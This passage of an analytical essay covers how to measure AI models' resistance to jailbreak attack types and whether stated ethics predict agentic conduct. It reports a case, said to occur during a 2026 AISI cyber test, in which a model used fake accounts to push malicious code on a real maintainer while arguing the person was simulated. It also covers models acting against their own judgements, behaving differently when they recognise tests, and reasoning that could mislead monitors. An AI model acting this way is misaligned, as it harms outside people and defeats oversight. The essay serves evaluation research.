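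Disagreement between judges can also be misleading. The ADVERSA pilot used its three target models as judges, and pairs of them gave the same score on a five-point scale between 41% and 60% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether a refusal was firm or soft, which does not affect the success rate, and all three judges agreed on each of the four successes. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues see the low agreement as evidence that judges are unreliable under attack, but it would matter more in a study that measured small changes in how firmly a model refused.

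### Chance

Suppose that five attack types each truly succeed 5% of the time, and that a tester makes 100 independent attempts with each. The standard error of each observed rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{100}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. By the normal approximation, the highest of five such rates is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, and the lowest is the same distance below it. The highest observed rate therefore averages about 7.5%, the lowest about 2.5% and the gap about 5 points, although no real gap exists. The gap would have to exceed about 8.4 points before chance alone would produce it less than once in twenty tests.

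More attempts reduce this false gap, while more attack types increase it.

| Attempts per attack type | Average gap, 5 types | Average gap, 20 types |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 points | 8.1 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |

When a study tests many attack types with few attempts each, a model that is equally vulnerable to all of them can appear more vulnerable to some by chance. Chance also inflates the worst-case figure, since the attack type with the highest observed success rate often has a lower true rate. Testing that type again on new requests gives a less biased estimate.

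These calculations treat every attempt as a separate trial, but repeated attempts on the same request are not independent evidence. Angell and colleagues measured how much results vary across repeated attempts by scoring ten responses to each attack prompt from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). For most prompts the scores varied little or not at all, but for nearly one in five they covered the whole range. A test with one response per prompt could have recorded these attacks as either complete failures or complete successes. A language model assigned the scores, so some of the variation may come from the scoring itself.

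Angell and colleagues used the average score across ten responses to measure an attack's strength and the highest score to measure its success. Both are reasonable summaries, but they can rank attacks differently. An attack that always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest has a rate of 20% by either measure. One that works 10% of the time on every request has an average of 10%, but it succeeds at least once in ten responses on 65% of requests.

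Some attacks also give less consistent results than others. Xu and colleagues used each attack to generate ten prompts for each of twelve harmful questions. With the automated search, all ten prompts had the same outcome on eleven of the questions, while an attack that hides the request inside an unrelated task had both successes and failures on every question. A single attempt per question would therefore measure the search quite well but the other attack badly.

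Using the same requests for every attack reduces the effect of chance. Suppose persuasion succeeds on 14 of 100 requests, role-play succeeds on 6, and both succeed on 5. Persuasion alone then succeeds on nine requests and role-play alone on one. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. A tester who treated the results as two separate samples would get about 6%, which is weaker evidence of a real difference.

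### A minimum design for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of attack types needs at least the following:

1. Put the same requests to the model under every attack type and under no attack, with the same system prompt. If the model is part of a product, use the product's own system prompt, then repeat the test with a few others.
2. Fix the number of attempts in advance, make it equal for every attack type, and publish success rates at several points up to that limit along with the cost.
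3. Use at least two different attacks for each type and spend similar effort on improving them. Check the attacker's messages for refusals, and try every attack on a model known to be weak.
4. Have people check random samples of flagged and unflagged responses from each attack type, without telling them which attack was used. With 200 flagged responses per type, the estimated share that is harmful has a margin of error of at most about 7 points.
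5. Take several responses to each prompt, but treat the request as the unit when calculating the uncertainty. Publish a margin of error for the gap itself as well as for each rate.
6. Test the apparently weakest attack type again on new requests before calling it the model's weak point.

The main test needs 40,000 responses with five attack types, two attacks per type, 400 requests and ten responses per prompt, even with only one prompt per request. A tester who cannot collect that many should usually reduce the number of responses per prompt before the number of requests, because for the same total number of responses, more requests give a more precise estimate of the average success rate.

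## Whether a steady stance in tests predicts what a model does

Most consistency tests record what a model says, such as a refusal or a verdict. But people increasingly use models as agents, which run commands, send messages and edit files over many steps with little supervision. A model that refuses to help with fraud under every attack type might still deceive someone while working on a difficult task, and a score based on its answers would not show this.

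*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the difference between answers and conduct the "response-behaviour gap" and notes that humans have one too. For example, people's moral opinions about eating meat are only weakly correlated with what they eat.

### The July incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models could break into a simulated computer network. It had given them real internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. After the permitted methods failed, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, using fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took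 unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs.

The pressure on Mythos 5 came from a hard task, not from anyone arguing for the attack or giving it a role as a criminal. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that mistake explained the attack. All six researchers work at AISI, which published the report on 23 October.

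The researchers started from the progress notes that Mythos 5 had written just before it submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks write such notes to summarise their work when the full record gets too long. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the notes, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task, with a simulator generating the results of its commands, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. Each model did 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification.

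With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its conduct did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The six were Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. Continuing the attack includes preparing for a harmful action as well as attempting one. Across ten models, including some older ones, 42% of runs met that definition.

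### Contradiction or inattention

These results could mean that the models recognised the harm and went ahead anyway, or that they recognised it only because somebody asked. The results also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people, so in many runs the model may have had no stance to contradict until a researcher raised the subject. That suggests a different remedy, which is to get the model to consider the harm before it acts.

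Inattention doesn't explain everything. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, for instance that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use one. Järviniemi and colleagues found that every clearly invalid reason, in any model, supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue, and they call this motivated reasoning. When they questioned Mythos 5 after each step of its attack, it said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned along the way and found evidence for that conclusion in only 1 of 25 runs. The stance a tester records before a long task may therefore change partway through.

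Anthropic's replays of the incident seem to conflict with AISI's. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when Anthropic's researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn of harm to real people. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. The results most likely differ because AISI's clarifications came after the attack had started. AISI's edited notes recorded that the model had already planted a deceptive message in the maintainer's project.

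### A wider test

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
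| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might well attack in an easier setting, and its score is weak evidence about its ethical stance. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

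### Models that recognise the test

Even a model's stated moral reasons may depend on evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs on these scenarios, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked far less. In the replays of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that such recognition generally led models not to attack, and they think it may partly explain Opus 5.5's clean record. They conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the newer models' improvement to better alignment.

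Anthropic is more optimistic. It suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations could be partly right, and the published results do not distinguish between them.

Recognising that the surroundings are simulated can bias a test the other way, because a model that has concluded that nobody real is involved may do things it would not do otherwise. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of their main analysis of the incident, and its 32% in the table is hard to interpret. They still advise testers to take bad conduct seriously when a model calls its surroundings simulated, since Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated.

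Evaluation awareness could also make a model look consistent across attack types. Suppose that a model never gives in when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of tests. If $q_k$ is its failure rate under attack type $k$ when it does not recognise a test, the measured rate is

$$(1-0.95)\,q_k$$

| Attack type (invented numbers) | Failure rate when the model recognises no test | Measured failure rate |
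|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 10% | 0.5% |
| Claimed authority | 20% | 1.0% |
| Role-play | 40% | 2.0% |
| Gap between attack types | 30 points | 1.5 points |

The rates would be low and nearly equal across attack types because the model is good at spotting tests, but the tester might infer a general ethical disposition. If blatant attacks such as role-play are also easier to recognise, the measured gap between attack types shrinks further.

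Excluding runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, but it had raised the idea itself in only 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers. The runs that remain after exclusion may also be the ones with the least suspicious scenarios, which may not be typical.

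*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's behaviour can depend on being tested. The model may have learned habits that happen to fit the style of test prompts, or it may behave well in tests to pursue different aims elsewhere. The paper argues that behaviour in tests alone cannot show which is happening. One possible check is to change the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues weakened test-dependent behaviour this way in 2025. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested.

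### Limits and the developer's reply

Järviniemi and colleagues tested only simulated cybersecurity tasks. They relied on the models' own reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify. Their explanation is that training may reward conclusions that help a model finish its task, but they lacked the training details needed to confirm it. Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the results, and it was also one of the models tested. The researchers did not vary the kind of pressure, so the study shows that a model can act against its stated stance, but not whether this differs between persuasion and role-play.

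Anthropic accepts much of the diagnosis. In August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task as the two alignment problems behind this incident and similar ones. The company also maintains that its normal safeguards would have stopped the behaviour at once. It adds, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, that the failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents". The claim about safeguards concerns the product, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues studied the model without them, and they note that motivated reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic had found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made the actions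 look legitimate.

### Stated judgements and choices in other studies

Whether a model acts on its stated ethical judgments depends a good deal on the model. For *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 248 scenarios with the help of two language models, covering five kinds of pressure, such as loyalty to a group or a forbidden shortcut. In one, a hospital will lose a bonus that pays for three jobs unless a clerk reports a shorter average waiting time than the true one. The model first judged what the clerk should do, then played the clerk in a separate conversation and had to choose. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, judged that the clerk should report the true figure, but entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts.

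OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement on about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, and did so less often on versions without the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B also acted against its own judgement more often under pressure. The test detected no such difference in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-OSS-20B. Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B started from the same pretrained model, so their later training must explain why their results differed.

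The comparison is slightly uneven, because the models could reason before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter. The pressure-free versions matter because they had the same imbalance. When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved closer to their judgements. But in scenarios where obeying a written rule would hurt an absent person, this reasoning pushed OLMo-3 towards the rule. Mythos 5 behaved somewhat similarly when an explicit ban stopped 22 of 25 attacks that 16 facts about the victim had not stopped.

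Reblitz-Richardson also reports a 2025 study, credited to Strakhov and Claude, in which 47.6% of 351 choices reversed when models acted with tools instead of answering hypothetically. The study took only one response in each mode, so chance accounts for some of the reversals. A model that picks one of two options 80% of the time in both modes would reverse $2\times0.8\times0.2=32\%$ of the time by chance alone.

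*Lumen-bench* (2026) recorded models' text and tool use together. Of the 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, a judge model classified 8.57% as combining a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. The share was 50.37% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.03% for GPT-4.1. A tester who read only the text would have recorded many of these cases as refusals.

The best evidence on the other side concerns large changes in training. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers trained to become harmful and then trained back. The models' stated intentions and self-assessments closely followed their scores on harmfulness tests at each stage. So a model's statements may reveal that its general character has changed, even if they are a poor guide to what it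 will do partway through a task. Singh's finding that verdicts and scenario choices can move in opposite directions is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from this evidence.

### What a test of conduct would have to record

A tester would need to present each situation to the model twice in separate conversations under every attack type, once as a question and once as a task with tools. Each pair has four possible outcomes.

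| | Does not act | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Says the act is wrong | The stance governs conduct, unless something else stopped the model | The stance fails to govern conduct |
| Says the act is acceptable | Something other than the stated stance prevented the act | The attack, or poor judgement, changed the stance itself |

A tester needs the number of harmful acts as well as the rate of contradiction, and the model's judgement with no attack as a reference. Suppose that with no attack a model calls all of 100 acts wrong and commits 10 of them. Under persuasion it calls only 20 of them wrong, and it commits 2 of those and all of the other 80. In both conditions it contradicts itself on 10% of the acts it calls wrong, but its harmful acts rise from 10 to 82.

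The record should also include how far each act went and why the model stopped, so that being blocked by a technical barrier isn't counted as an ethical refusal. Harmless tasks with the same tools would show whether the model can use them. Without that check, the three models in *Lumen-bench* that made no substantive calls might have been showing restraint or incompetence. Anthropic's replays are a reason to apply each kind of pressure both before the model starts and after it has committed itself. For every run, the tester should note any sign that the model recognised a test or a simulation, and ask the model about it afterwards.

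Realism is the hardest part to provide. AISI has stopped giving models internet access in this kind of challenge until it has stricter controls. This protects strangers like the maintainer, but it may make the next challenge easier for models to recognise as a test.
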